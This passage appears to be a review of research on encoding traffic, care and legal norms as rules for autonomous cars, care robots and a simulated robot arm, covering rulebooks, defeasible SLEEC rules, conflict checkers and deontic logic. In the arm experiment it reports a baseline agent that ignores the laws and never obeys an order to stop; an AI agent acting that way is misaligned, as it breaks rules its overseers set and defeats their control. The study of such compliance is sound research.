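In one scenario, the car is about to turn left at a busy intersection when an ambulance comes up behind it. The car moves aside, returns to its lane and starts to cross, then brakes hard because an impatient driver cuts in. The researchers ran this scenario with several measures of violation. Their own measure combines how far the car is out of its lane with how long it stays out. With a measure that counted only time, the car moved aside for the ambulance, left the road and never came back. This probably happened because every plan that still had the car partly outside the lane after three seconds got the same score, so starting to steer back did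 not improve the score.

### Do people agree with the ranking?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with people's judgements. They built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. On Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, 65 experienced North American drivers watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the more reasonable driving. The drivers made 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers used a statistical model to turn these choices into a score for each video, and used the scores to determine the crowd's preference in every pair.

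Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. It matched the crowd's choice in 78.9 percent of the pairs where its rules favored one option. The rules gave no answer for 118 pairs, mostly because one option did better on the gap to the car's left and the other on the gap to its right, and the experts had not ranked those two rules against each other.

Viewers also disagreed with one another. In 45 percent of the pairs, more than 90 percent of viewers chose the same video, but in 11 percent of the pairs, at most 60 percent did. The median viewer agreed with the crowd's preference 84.1 percent of the time.

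*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test a rulebook that ranks groups of rules. Rules that prevent crashes come first, followed by rules about keeping to the road, then several groups about clearance and predictability. The table compares the results with two of the earlier models.

| Model | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Experts' rulebook, with a decision tree for undecided pairs | 78.4% |
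| Grouped rulebook, one fixed order | 80.9% |
| Random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the data | 82.3% |
| Grouped rulebook, best order for each scenario | 86.0% |

The fixed ranking does almost as well as the random forest, which is encouraging because a ranking is easier for a person to read. The researchers seem to have picked each scenario's order using the same choices they then scored it on, so the last figure, 86 percent, is closer to an upper limit than to what a car would achieve on a new street.

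Even then, the ranking differs from the crowd's preference on about one pair in seven. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch with their fixed order to disagreement among the viewers, which is probably right for the close votes. But a rulebook only has to match the crowd's overall preference, which it could do more often than any single viewer, so some of the mismatch must come from the rules themselves.

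In one case, several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the default ranking favours a lane change to keep the required distance. Most viewers wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Counting only the distance lost through the car's own movements might have fixed this without changing the ranking.

The exact definition of a rule also affects the results. When the researchers required only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, 69 choices changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

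These studies provide little evidence about the van, because neither rulebook included progress when the researchers compared it with the crowd's judgments. The comparisons therefore don't test whether people would rather wait or cross the line. The videos also had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and they didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. A maneuver that people judge "more reasonable" can also be illegal.

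*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) reports a newer, much smaller survey that checked whether a scripted ranking of plans looked sensible. In it, 21 people compared pairs of plans in seven scenarios. They saw only the simplified overhead view that the software uses. This makes the comparison fair to the software, but a hazard missing from that view could not affect their answers.

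### When a tiny gain decides

A strict ranking gives the lower rules no influence unless the higher ones tie exactly. In an example from Halder and colleagues, where lower scores are better, a plan that scores 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower beats one that scores 3.006 and 2, although nobody would notice the difference on the higher rule. On the street with the van, if traffic flow ranks above the solid line, the car will cross the line even to save the drivers behind it one second.

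The levels are meant to keep a small difference in progress from overriding the lane rule. Two of the plans for passing the broken-down vehicle differ slightly in progress, and a strict comparison would favour the one that gets further. Because both fall into the same progress level, the car compares them on the lane rule and takes the plan that strays less from its lane.

A simpler remedy would be to ignore any difference below some tolerance, but this can send the planner round in circles. Suppose the planner ignores differences of less than 10 centimetres in the gap to the van and then compares the time over the line:

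- Plan A is 0 centimetres short and spends 3 seconds over the line.
- Plan B is 8 centimetres short and spends 2 seconds over it.
- Plan C is 16 centimetres short and spends 1 second over it.

Plan B beats plan A and C beats B, but A beats C because a difference of 16 centimetres is too large to ignore. Fixed levels avoid this circle by giving every plan a definite place in the order, but they can also separate plans that are nearly the same. If a new level starts at 10 centimetres, plans that are 9.9 and 10.1 centimetres short count as different, and the lower rules again don't affect the choice between them.

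Levels also allow compromises that are impossible under the other two methods. For example, one plan might break only the first of two rules, by 10 points, another only the second, by 10, and a third both rules, by 6 each. No choice of weights makes the third plan best, because its weighted sum is always higher than that of at least one of the others. It is never best under a strict ranking either. But if violations of up to 6 points on the first rule count as negligible, the third plan is best.

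The designer still has to choose where each level begins. Halder and colleagues spaced the levels evenly for most of their rules but had to set the upper end of the scale by hand for each one. Choosing levels still requires a judgement about how much harm to overlook, but it is easier than setting penalties because a traffic engineer can say which speeding violations are equally bad without comparing them to a blocked road.

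### Grouping the rules

Ranking rules one by one becomes impractical when there are many of them. Chang and colleagues point out that 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders, including those that leave some rules unranked. Their seven groups can be strictly ordered in only 5,040 ways. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's software and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They would sort these into about a dozen groups.

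Grouping rules can also ensure that any two can be compared. Manas and colleagues describe a method by Xiao and colleagues that puts every rule into a class of rules with equal priority and ranks all the classes.

But the planner needs a way to choose between plans that break different rules in the same group. Censi and colleagues let it add up weighted scores within a group. In one experiment, the car had to change lanes near an intersection. One rule discouraged changing lanes late, and another of equal rank discouraged turning sharply. The weight on the sharp-turn rule determined the car's path. Grouping therefore brings back the problem of setting penalties, though a badly chosen weight can't make a comfort rule outweigh a collision.

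### Who decides the order?

Small choices in the ranking can have serious effects. In Halder and colleagues' test with 12 rules, staying in the lane ranks above giving way at an intersection. If neither a collision nor an unsafe gap is likely, the car will take another driver's right of way to avoid drifting slightly out of its lane. Staying in the lane also ranks far above keeping to the schedule, so a car behind a broken-down vehicle would apparently wait, although in an earlier example from the same researchers it drives round. The researchers chose these orders to test a planner, but a manufacturer would have to justify the order it used.

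Censi and colleagues also tested a case in which the car can't avoid a crash. It is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 metres to stop. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to slow down. If avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

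The second order protects the company from blame but leads to a harder crash. One argument for it is that the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong and shouldn't be hit to soften someone else's accident. But the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should come from national or global regulation after a public debate, not from engineers.

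A regulator could hardly publish one ranking of rules for all occasions. Chang and colleagues suggest that progress might rank above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty, and that distance from others should carry more weight for a car with weak brakes. Someone has to specify when each of these exceptions to the general ranking applies.

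## Rules with exceptions for a care robot

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, write exceptions into each rule instead of ranking rules against one another. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. A SLEEC rule is defeasible, meaning it holds unless an exception applies, and has the form "when this happens, do that, unless something else is the case".

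The main example is a robot, still under development, that helps a person dress at home. It has arms for handling clothes, cameras that follow the person's limbs, a speaker and microphone, and a touch screen. It can open and close the curtains and call a human support team. It also monitors the user's well-being, as a human carer would without thinking.

### From principles to rules

The motorway formulas started from a statute, but no statute covers most of what a carer does. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers to write the rules together, in five stages:

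1. The group chooses the principles that matter for this robot in this setting, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. It finds something concrete to stand in for each principle and links it to what the robot can do. Consent stands in for autonomy, for example, and the robot can hear it through voice recognition. From these links the group writes simple first rules, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, open them".
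3. It looks for ways in which following each rule could harm someone or violate another principle.
4. Where two principles conflict, it decides which matters more in that situation and writes an exception.
5. It rates how the longer rule affects each principle, then takes the rule back to stage 3, because an exception can cause new problems.

The group stops when another round seems unlikely to improve the rule. Townsend and colleagues don't expect a complete list of exceptions, and they quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

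The second stage can also affect the robot's design. An infrared motion sensor intrudes less on privacy than a camera-based one. The dressing robot can call the support team by voice alone, partly because a user in distress may be undressed.

Townsend and colleagues deliberately don't give the principles a general ranking, so privacy can take priority in one exception but not in the next, as in their rule about curtains.

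### The curtain rule, case by case

In the first version of the rule, the robot opens the curtains whenever the user asks, which respects the user's autonomy. Townsend and colleagues then add an exception to protect privacy. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This refusal might upset some users, so under a second exception the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

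| The user asks and is | What the robot should do | Effect on the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed and calm | Open the curtains | Respects autonomy |
| Dressed and highly distressed | Open the curtains | Respects autonomy |
| Undressed and calm | Keep them closed and explain why | Protects privacy at the expense of autonomy |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Open the curtains | Avoids psychological harm at the expense of privacy |

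If the user doesn't ask, the rule has no effect.

The rule in the third row is debatable. The user presumably knows that they are undressed, and may not care who sees them. The robot also refuses a user who insists calmly but obeys one who screams, so the rule rewards distress. A human carer would probably ask "are you sure?" and then do as the user wished. An exception for users who confirm the request would protect both privacy and autonomy, and the robot would only have to ask one question. Townsend and colleagues suggest a different addition, for when the room is dark at night and nobody outside can see in.

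### What "unless" means

A robot can't execute a rule written in English, and "unless" is harder to translate into a form it can execute than it looks. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Strictly, this means only that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. Many people would also conclude that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely from there.

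The difference matters for the curtains. If "open them unless the user is undressed" strictly ruled out opening them for an undressed user, the exception for distress would contradict it. Troquard and colleagues therefore use these definitions, written with the same symbols as the motorway formulas:

A unless B = (¬B ⇒ A)

A unless B, in which case C = (¬B ⇒ A) ∧ (B ⇒ C)

Applying the second definition once for each exception turns the curtain rule into three formulas:

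asked ∧ dressed ⇒ open

asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed ⇒ keep_closed ∧ explain

asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed ⇒ open

The robot's sensors supply the values of "asked", "dressed" and "distressed", and a standard reasoning program works out what the robot must do. Troquard and colleagues show this in ordinary logic and in the programming languages Prolog and Answer Set Programming.

The choice of language affects how the robot handles missing information. In the Prolog version, anything the program can't establish counts as false. A robot that can't tell whether the user is dressed therefore treats them as undressed and keeps the curtains closed, which is cautious. But if it can't tell whether the user is distressed, it treats them as calm, which is less cautious. In ordinary logic, a missing fact stays unknown. If the robot knows only that a calm user has asked for the curtains to be opened,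 it can't conclude whether to open them. If the user is highly distressed, it can conclude that it should open them, because this follows whether or not the user is dressed.

### Two readings of the same exceptions

The curtain rule hides an ambiguity that can matter a great deal in other rules. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One of them applies during training, when the patient is not exercising:

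- Show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage them,
- unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask on the screen how they want to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then feels a sharp pain in the knee. This robot uses the definition by Troquard and colleagues, under which an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. The patient did enough repetitions, so the first exception does not hold and the robot shows the next exercise a minute later. It alerts the nurse only if the patient has also done too few repetitions and already received encouragement.

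SLEECVAL, another tool for SLEEC rules, which Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues built (*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, 2023), interprets such a list differently. A later exception overrides everything before it if its condition holds. Under this reading, the robot would alert the nurse about the knee. Troquard and colleagues mention this reading as a possible alternative. Both readings give the same result for the curtains, which the robot opens if the user is dressed.

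De Sanctis and colleagues say they chose the order deliberately, so that the robot can distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem and doesn't interrupt sessions unnecessarily. They add that the robot's main program should deal with severe physical problems. That division of work is reasonable if the main program does deal with them. But a nurse who reviewed the rule in English would probably expect the robot to alert her whenever an exercise hurt someone.

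### Searching a rule set for faults

SLEECVAL compares the rules two at a time, skipping pairs that have no event or condition in common. For each remaining pair, it works out what the robot could do, in one-second steps, while following both rules. Suppose one rule requires the dressing robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them while the user is undressed. If an undressed user asks and three seconds pass, the robot has no permitted next step, because it can neither wait longer nor open the curtains. SLEECVAL finds this case, reports a conflict and prints the sequence of events that leads to it.

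It also checks for redundant rules. If one rule requires the robot to finish dressing the user and another requires it to finish within two minutes, the first adds nothing.

Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose one rule requires the robot to call support by voice or video, a second forbids video while the user is undressed, and a third forbids voice calls at night. The robot can follow any two of these rules, but it can't follow all three when the user is undressed at night.

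*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, which checks the whole set of rules at once. It can also find gaps, where the rules fail to prevent something harmful, and rules so strict that they stop the robot from doing its job. To do this, it needs the people writing the rules to list what must never happen and what the robot must always remain able to do. The tool therefore can't find a gap that involves a danger nobody listed.

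Calinescu and colleagues apply both kinds of check to a home robot that helps a person with mild impairments to cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case don't call for four minutes.

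If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the first rule requires the robot to call emergency support while the second still forbids it. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but it also shortens the ban when there is no fire, so the robot could call emergency support a minute after a person has clearly refused it. An exception for fire would remove the conflict and leave the ban unchanged in other cases.

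The second fault is more serious. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the rule stops the robot from calling for help when the person needs it most. This can happen even if the two rules don't conflict. The whole-set check finds the fault because helping an unresponsive person is on the list of things the robot must be able to do. To fix it, the ban should apply only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

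Another check compares the robot's design with the rules. In one example, the design lets the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software finds a sequence in which the robot keeps fetching ingredients after a fall and calls for help after five minutes, one minute too late.

### What the checks found

The table shows results for the four robots. The first three rows list faults that software found, and the last row shows what experts changed in interviews.

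| Robot | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | 9 | 4 conflicts, 2 redundancies |
| Firefighting drone | 7 | 1 conflict, 7 redundancies |
| Home robot (sample of its rules) | 3 | 1 conflict, 1 rule that blocks necessary help |
| Rehabilitation robot | 9 | Clearer wording, corrected labels and a new rule about tired patients |

The drone's rules conflict over a loud low-battery alarm. One rule requires the alarm if a person is nearby, while an exception in another rule forbids it because a person is nearby. The dressing robot's nine rules contain four conflicts, which is a lot for such a small set. People would probably have missed some of them, so the checks are useful.

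The checks are also fairly fast. SLEECVAL checked the dressing robot's nine rules in under 30 seconds on a laptop. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect full sets of 100 to 200 rules to take no more than tens of minutes, but this looks optimistic. The number of rule pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rules, so 30 seconds for nine rules becomes about an hour for 100 and four hours for 200. Even four hours is acceptable for a check that engineers run before the robot goes into service.

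Eight people, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, tried SLEECVAL on rules for their own projects. They found it easy to use but wanted clearer explanations of the conflicts. Their feedback was about the tool, so it doesn't show that the dressing robot's rules are good.

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four researchers about the rehabilitation robot's rules. All four worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods, so they could judge whether the rules were well formed. But the method calls for asking carers and users too, and a physiotherapist might have objected to the rule about sore knees.

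### Experts who disagree

The four researchers agreed that the robot should refuse to share a patient's medical data without consent, but they disagreed about the reason for this rule. Two thought the refusal protected the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues sided with the third, which changed only the principle listed beside the rule.

A disagreement about the curtains would be harder to settle. A carer might open them for any adult who asks, while a lawyer might worry about neighbours seeing a person with dementia undressed. Townsend and colleagues accept that discussion may sharpen such a dispute instead of resolving it, and that some moral conflicts may have no solution. They argue that discussion still gives the rules legitimacy because it identifies what people agree on and lets them set a policy for the rest. Calinescu and colleagues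 would cancel a robot if the people involved can't agree on its rules. This is a sensible precaution for a robot that could injure someone, but it seems excessive for a dispute over curtains, where the designers could let each user choose.

### Consistent rules that are still wrong

A rule set can be free of conflicts and still make the robot behave badly. Another of Townsend and colleagues' rules tells the robot to close the curtains when it dresses someone, unless they are on the third floor or above, where passers-by can't see in. The rule for requests to open the curtains has no such exception, so the robot refuses when an undressed user on the fifth floor calmly asks for daylight, even though it could have dressed the same person with the curtains open. A search for conflicts wouldn't report this problem because the two rules don't contradict each other there.

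On the ground floor, the same two rules can conflict. If the robot is dressing a highly distressed user who asks it to open the curtains, one rule requires it to open them and the other requires it to keep them closed. This assumes that the second rule applies throughout the dressing.

One of the rehabilitation robot's rules seems to contain a mistake. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to keep the door open. As printed, the rule ends with an exception under which the robot does nothing if it has not asked for permission. The robot would therefore ask only if it had already asked, so it would never ask. De Sanctis and colleagues presumably meant the reverse, and the version they ran may have been correct. But they derived the expected test results from the rules, so their tests couldn't have caught such a mistake.

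### Sensing distress and consent

Some conditions in these rules are easy to measure. The rehabilitation robot treats a room as too warm at 26 degrees Celsius or more, which a thermometer can measure. It is much harder to tell whether a user is "highly distressed". The dressing robot would have to infer this from the user's voice, face and smart watch, and people show distress in very different ways.

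When distress is rare, a robot can apply an exception for distressed users mostly by mistake. Suppose undressed users ask for open curtains 1,000 times and are highly distressed on 10 of these occasions. The robot detects nine of the 10 but also mistakes 5 percent of the calm users for distressed ones. It then opens the curtains nine times for distressed users and about 50 times for calm ones. These mistakes are fairly mild, since the calm users had also asked for open curtains. The same detector would cause more trouble if a rule let the robot override a refusal.

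Distress also comes in degrees, while the formulas allow only true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A robot could then treat a user as somewhat distressed and weigh this against privacy. But it would still have to open the curtains or leave them closed, so the designer would need to choose a cut-off.

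Designers also have to decide how long each kind of consent lasts and how a user can withdraw it. Calinescu and colleagues point out that the robot reads its sensors many times a second, while a person's agreement may last for days or weeks. A robot that asked before every movement would be unbearable, but one that relied on last week's "yes" might dress someone who no longer wanted its help.

### From simulation to a physical robot

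De Sanctis and colleagues have built software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot works. It runs alongside the robot's own program and repeats three steps:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the patient is not exercising".
2. An enforcer applies the rules to these conditions and works out what the robot must do.
3. An executor turns each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's own program, which carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

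The rules are separate from the robot's program, so engineers can replace them without rewriting it, even while the robot is running.

The researchers tested the nine rehabilitation rules with 750 random combinations of conditions, and the software chose the expected action every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for a conversation or an exercise session. But the test program supplied the conditions directly and only simulated the robot's actions. The results therefore show that the software applies the rules as written, but the test did not check whether a robot can recognise a tired or distressed patient.

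Speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle for sets of this size. Troquard and colleagues proved that working out what follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A working robot has an easier task, because its sensors have already given each condition a value. De Sanctis and colleagues tested artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as one, and found that the time to apply the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

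Little of this has run on physical robots so far. Calinescu and colleagues describe how their rules would constrain the home robot, a wheeled machine with an arm, but give no results from running them on it. De Sanctis and colleagues implemented one rule, about exercises, on a humanoid robot called ARI. It showed a patient's exercise on its screen and, when certain conditions held, asked how the user wanted to continue. This was a proof of concept, with no measurements of how well ARI recognised the conditions or how patients responded. The prototype also can't handle time limits yet, so it can't time the one-minute rest before the next exercise. Nor can it follow another of the nine rules, which requires the robot to alert a nurse if it can't wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes.

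## A robot arm whose plans are checked against rules before it moves

The care robot applies its rules to its current sensor readings. But a robot that must stay out of an area also has to look ahead, because once it is inside, it has already broken the rule. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues test this on a simulated robot arm in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. Before each movement, their software predicts the result and checks the prediction against a small set of laws.

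The arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and has to reach the opposite one, so the straight route always crosses the centre. The cube may enter the centre only when a sign is green. Early in the run the sign turns yellow, and the cube must then visit one of two yellow check-in cells. When it arrives, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre. Otherwise the sign turns red and the arm has to stop. Waldner and colleagues compare the check-in to scanning a key card at a security checkpoint.

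### Predicting the result of a push

The planner gets a camera image and the state of the arm, but not the cube's position. It plans with a world model, a neural network that predicts how an action will change the scene. The model comes from *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and has two parts. A vision network already trained on a large collection of images divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second network predicts the numbers for the next image from those for the last few images and the robot's actions. It learns from recorded movements, without rewards, so the same model can be used for different tasks.

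A legal rule can't refer to thousands of unlabelled numbers, so Waldner and colleagues trained two "probes", small models that turn the numbers into facts. One estimates the cube's position and the other estimates the sign's colour.

The planner then searches for a good push:

1. It tries many pushes from the present scene and predicts the result of each.
2. From the predicted results it tries further pushes, up to three in a row, so the possibilities branch like a tree.
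3. The position probe estimates where the cube would be after each push, and the software checks this against the rules.
4. The planner picks a branch that reaches the goal or ends close to it.
5. The arm makes only the first push of that branch. The planner then starts again from a new image.

### Rules that normally hold

The laws are in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic can express what an agent must or may do, and its rules are defeasible, like the care robot's. In the motorway formulas, the arrow ⇒ stood for a plain "if … then". Here it means "normally", as in these two rules from the experiment:

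R2: cube ⇒ must (not in centre)

R4: green sign ⇒ may (in centre)

The designers ranked R4 above R2. When the sign is yellow, only R2, the ban, applies. When it is green, both rules apply and contradict each other, so the reasoning program follows R4. R2 stays in the rule set and takes effect again if the sign turns yellow again.

R4 is a permission, not an obligation, and the difference affects what the arm has to do. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) discusses a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign allows them. If a programmer writes the exception as an obligation and it overrides the ban, every driver who reaches the sign must make a U-turn. If R4 used "must", the arm would likewise have to move the cube into the centre whenever the sign was green.

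Other rules define terms. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a ban on proceeding at a red light and a permission to turn right there if it is safe. To recognise the permission as an exception to the ban, software needs a further rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of "safe", perhaps that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

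If two contradictory rules apply and neither ranks higher, the program derives neither obligation. Governatori and colleagues describe a park with one rule that bans vehicles and another that requires emergency vehicles to enter. Without a ranking, an ambulance has no duty either to enter or to stay out. Entering and staying out are both "weakly permitted", which means only that no prohibition of either follows from the rules.

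The rules for the red sign deliberately create such a stalemate. When the sign is red, R3 requires the cube to be in the centre, which contradicts R2. R9 then stops the arm, because it applies whenever entering and staying out are both permitted. This is a roundabout and fragile way to write "stop at red". When the sign is green, the cube may enter but doesn't have to, so staying out is also weakly permitted on the plain definition, and R9 should stop the arm then too. The arm does move at green in the experiment, so the program must use a narrower definition, presumably one that counts only permissions arising from obligations. Someone who read the rules without knowing that definition would wrongly expect the arm to stop at green.

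### A duty to leave

R10 covers the case in which the cube is already where it shouldn't be:

R10: cube ⇒ must (not in centre) ⊗ must (leave centre)

The symbol ⊗ means "or, failing that". The duty to leave applies only when the facts show that the cube is in the centre, and it changes the arm's goal to the nearest legal cell.

Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies because someone has failed in another duty. People handle such duties easily, but they cause trouble in logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates the problem with four statements that can all be true:

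1. You ought to keep your promise to help a friend.
2. It ought to be that if you keep the promise, you don't apologise.
3. If you break the promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You break the promise.

In standard deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 imply that you ought not to apologise, and statements 3 and 4 imply that you ought to. A robot that reasoned this way would have contradictory instructions as soon as it broke a rule, when clear instructions matter most. The ⊗ chain avoids the contradiction by ordering the duties.

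The chain also affects what counts as compliance. In another example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must pay within seven days. If they don't, they must pay 5 percent interest, and if they fail to do that, 10 percent. A customer who pays the 10 percent has still complied with the contract, though less fully than one who paid on time. By this logic, a cube that enters the centre and leaves again has complied with R10. But it has broken R2, which contains the same ban with no fallback. In their results, Waldner and colleagues count a run as law-abiding only if no part of the cube enters the centre while it is off-limits.

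### Four ways to treat a forbidden push

The experiment compares four agents that use the same planner but differ in how they treat a push that would put the cube in a forbidden place.

| Agent | Treatment of a forbidden push |
|---|---|
| Realistic | Ignores the rules |
| Social | Discards the push while building the tree |
| Deviant | Keeps the push but adds 6.7 cm to the plan's final distance from the goal |
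| Oracle | Discards the push, using true positions from the simulator |

The social agent treats the law as a hard constraint, while the deviant agent adds a penalty of 6.7 centimetres for each forbidden push. Suppose a plan that avoids the centre would end 20 centimetres from the goal, and a plan with one forbidden push would end 10 centimetres from it. The deviant agent scores the second plan at 10 + 6.7 = 16.7, which is lower than 20, so it breaks the law. If the second plan needed two forbidden pushes, it would score 23.4, and the agent would avoid the centre. The penalty is half the width of a cell, which is unrelated to the reason for closing the centre.

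Neufeld combined the same logic with separate scores for reward and violations in an agent that learned to play a version of Pac-Man where eating ghosts is forbidden. The agent learned not to eat the ghosts, regardless of the size of the punishment for a forbidden move.

### What happened in 400 runs

Each agent did 400 runs. The realistic agent got the cube to its goal in 99.8 percent of them but rarely obeyed the law. The social agent obeyed the law in 64.7 percent, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent, and reached the goal in 66.2 percent. The deviant agent fell between the other two, reaching the goal in 95.8 percent and respecting the ban on the centre in 44.8 percent.

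The social agent mostly failed because of the penalty for breaking the law, so the results don't show that obeying the law makes the task a third less likely to succeed. If the cube slipped into the centre before the check-in because of a bad prediction, the sign turned red and the social agent obeyed the order to stop. The realistic agent received the same order at 523 steps and never complied. A different penalty, such as sending the cube back to its start, might have given the social agent a much higher success rate with the same number of violations.

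The agents also responded differently to the sign. The social agent moved the cube into the centre on 7.4 percent of the decisions where it could have while the centre was off-limits, and on 53.5 percent when the sign was green. The realistic agent's rate fell from 72.7 percent under the ban to 35.6 percent with permission. This makes it less likely that the social agent's rate rose simply because the cube tends to be nearer the centre later in a run, when the sign is green.

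### When the facts are wrong

The oracle agent obeyed the law in 93 percent of its runs. Waldner and colleagues attribute the 28.3-percentage-point gap between it and the social agent to errors in the facts fed into the rules. They call this the "grounding isomorphism gap", where isomorphism means a match between the law and its encoding.

On average, the cube ended up 3.1 centimetres from where the world model and the probe predicted. A cube in the middle of a cell next to the centre has a clearance of (13.3 − 9)/2 = 2.15 centimetres, so an average error in the wrong direction is enough to break the law. One push in ten missed by at least 6.7 centimetres. If such misses were independent, a run of ten pushes would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one. One push in a hundred missed by at least 19 centimetres, which is more than the width of a cell.

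The measurement combines two kinds of error. The world model can mispredict where a push will send the cube, and the probe can give the wrong position for the cube in the predicted scene. An engineer would need to separate the two to fix the problem, because a better probe doesn't help if the world model predicts that the cube will slide the wrong way.

Wrong facts can also create duties that shouldn't exist. R10 required the social agent to leave the centre 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there, so the arm corrected for a violation that hadn't happened. No compliance score measures this wasted effort. A driverless car might similarly swerve back from a line it hadn't crossed.

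*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) lets norms depend on what an agent believes as well as on the facts. This raises the question of whether an agent that acts correctly on a false belief should count as law-abiding. A person who drives into a closed street because the sign has fallen down is usually less to blame than one who ignores the sign. But a robot that breaks a rule because of a false belief can be just as dangerous to people nearby as one that breaks it deliberately.

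When the software treated the cube as larger than it was, adding a safety margin of 4 centimetres, the social agent's abidance rose from 64.7 to 88.7 percent. Its success rate also rose, because fewer violations led to fewer red signs. The margin closed most of the gap to the oracle's 93 percent abidance, although the oracle might also do better with a margin.

### Four readings of "not in the centre"

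The rule "The cube must not be in the centre cell" has no vague terms like "reasonable" or "impede", but it is still ambiguous. It leaves unclear whether the cube counts as being in the cell when any part of it is, or only when its midpoint is. It also leaves unclear whether the rule applies throughout a push or only where the cube comes to rest.

Suppose the arm pushes the cube diagonally from the top middle cell to the left middle cell, both of which are legal. Halfway there, the cube's midpoint passes the corner of the centre cell, and about a quarter of the cube is inside that cell. Whether this breaks the law depends on how the law is interpreted.

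Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under all four readings, checking only the ban on the centre. The table shows the share of runs that complied.

| Agent | Any part, whole path | Midpoint, whole path | Any part, at rest | Midpoint, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 11.3% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 35.2% |
| Social | 65.5% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 97.8% |
| Deviant | 44.8% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 68.0% |

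The social agent's score varies by 32.3 points across the four readings, even though the arm's behaviour is the same in each. If a regulator required 90 percent compliance, this agent would pass under two readings and fail under the other two. The agents rank in the same order in every column, so their ranking is more reliable than any single score. Chang and colleagues faced a similar choice, between using a car's centre and using its whole body, but it had a much smaller effect.

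The "any part" columns differ by about 71 runs, in which the social agent's cube was clear of the centre whenever it came to rest but clipped it during a push. These are about half of the 138 runs in which the agent broke the ban on the strictest reading. The planner receives images only when the cube is at rest, so its images never show these violations.

The figures come from rescoring, and an agent built for one reading would plan differently. For example, a planner that only had to keep the cube's midpoint out could take shorter routes close to the centre, and might then score below 94.8 percent.

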